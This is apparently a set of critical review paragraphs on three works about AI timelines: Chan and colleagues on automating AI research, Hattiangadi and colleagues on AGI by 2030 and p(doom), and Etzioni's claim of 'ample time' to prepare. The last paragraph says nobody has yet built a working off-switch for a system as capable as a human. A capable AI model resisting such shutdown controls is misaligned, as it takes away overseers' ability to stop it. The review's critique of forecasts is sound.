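Chan and colleagues could fix the worst faults in their paper by rewording it. The abstract should claim no more than the main text does, and "automated" should become "completed about half the time". They could also publish their own probabilities for full automation by, say, 2028 and 2035, even if the 22 authors disagree. But narrowing the estimates of *r*, or showing whether experiments have to grow along with training runs, requires data on how AI companies divide their spending between staff and computing power. Such data is part of what Chan and colleagues want governments to collect.

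Hattiangadi and colleagues could keep most of their article if they changed its conclusion:

Nobody has shown that AGI will arrive by 2030. Governments should not rely on it to solve the climate crisis, and companies that say it is near should have to give their evidence.

Justifying the word "minuscule" would require evidence of an obstacle that AI companies are very unlikely to overcome by 2030. For a p(doom) without a deadline, it would also require evidence that nobody will ever build AGI, or that AGI will be safe.

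Etzioni's advice can be corrected by rewording it as "start preparing when the first sign appears", a clear rule under which people should prepare now. Rewording doesn't support his reassurance that there will be "ample time". That needs evidence about how long it takes to build an off-switch that works on a system as capable as a human, and nobody has built one yet.
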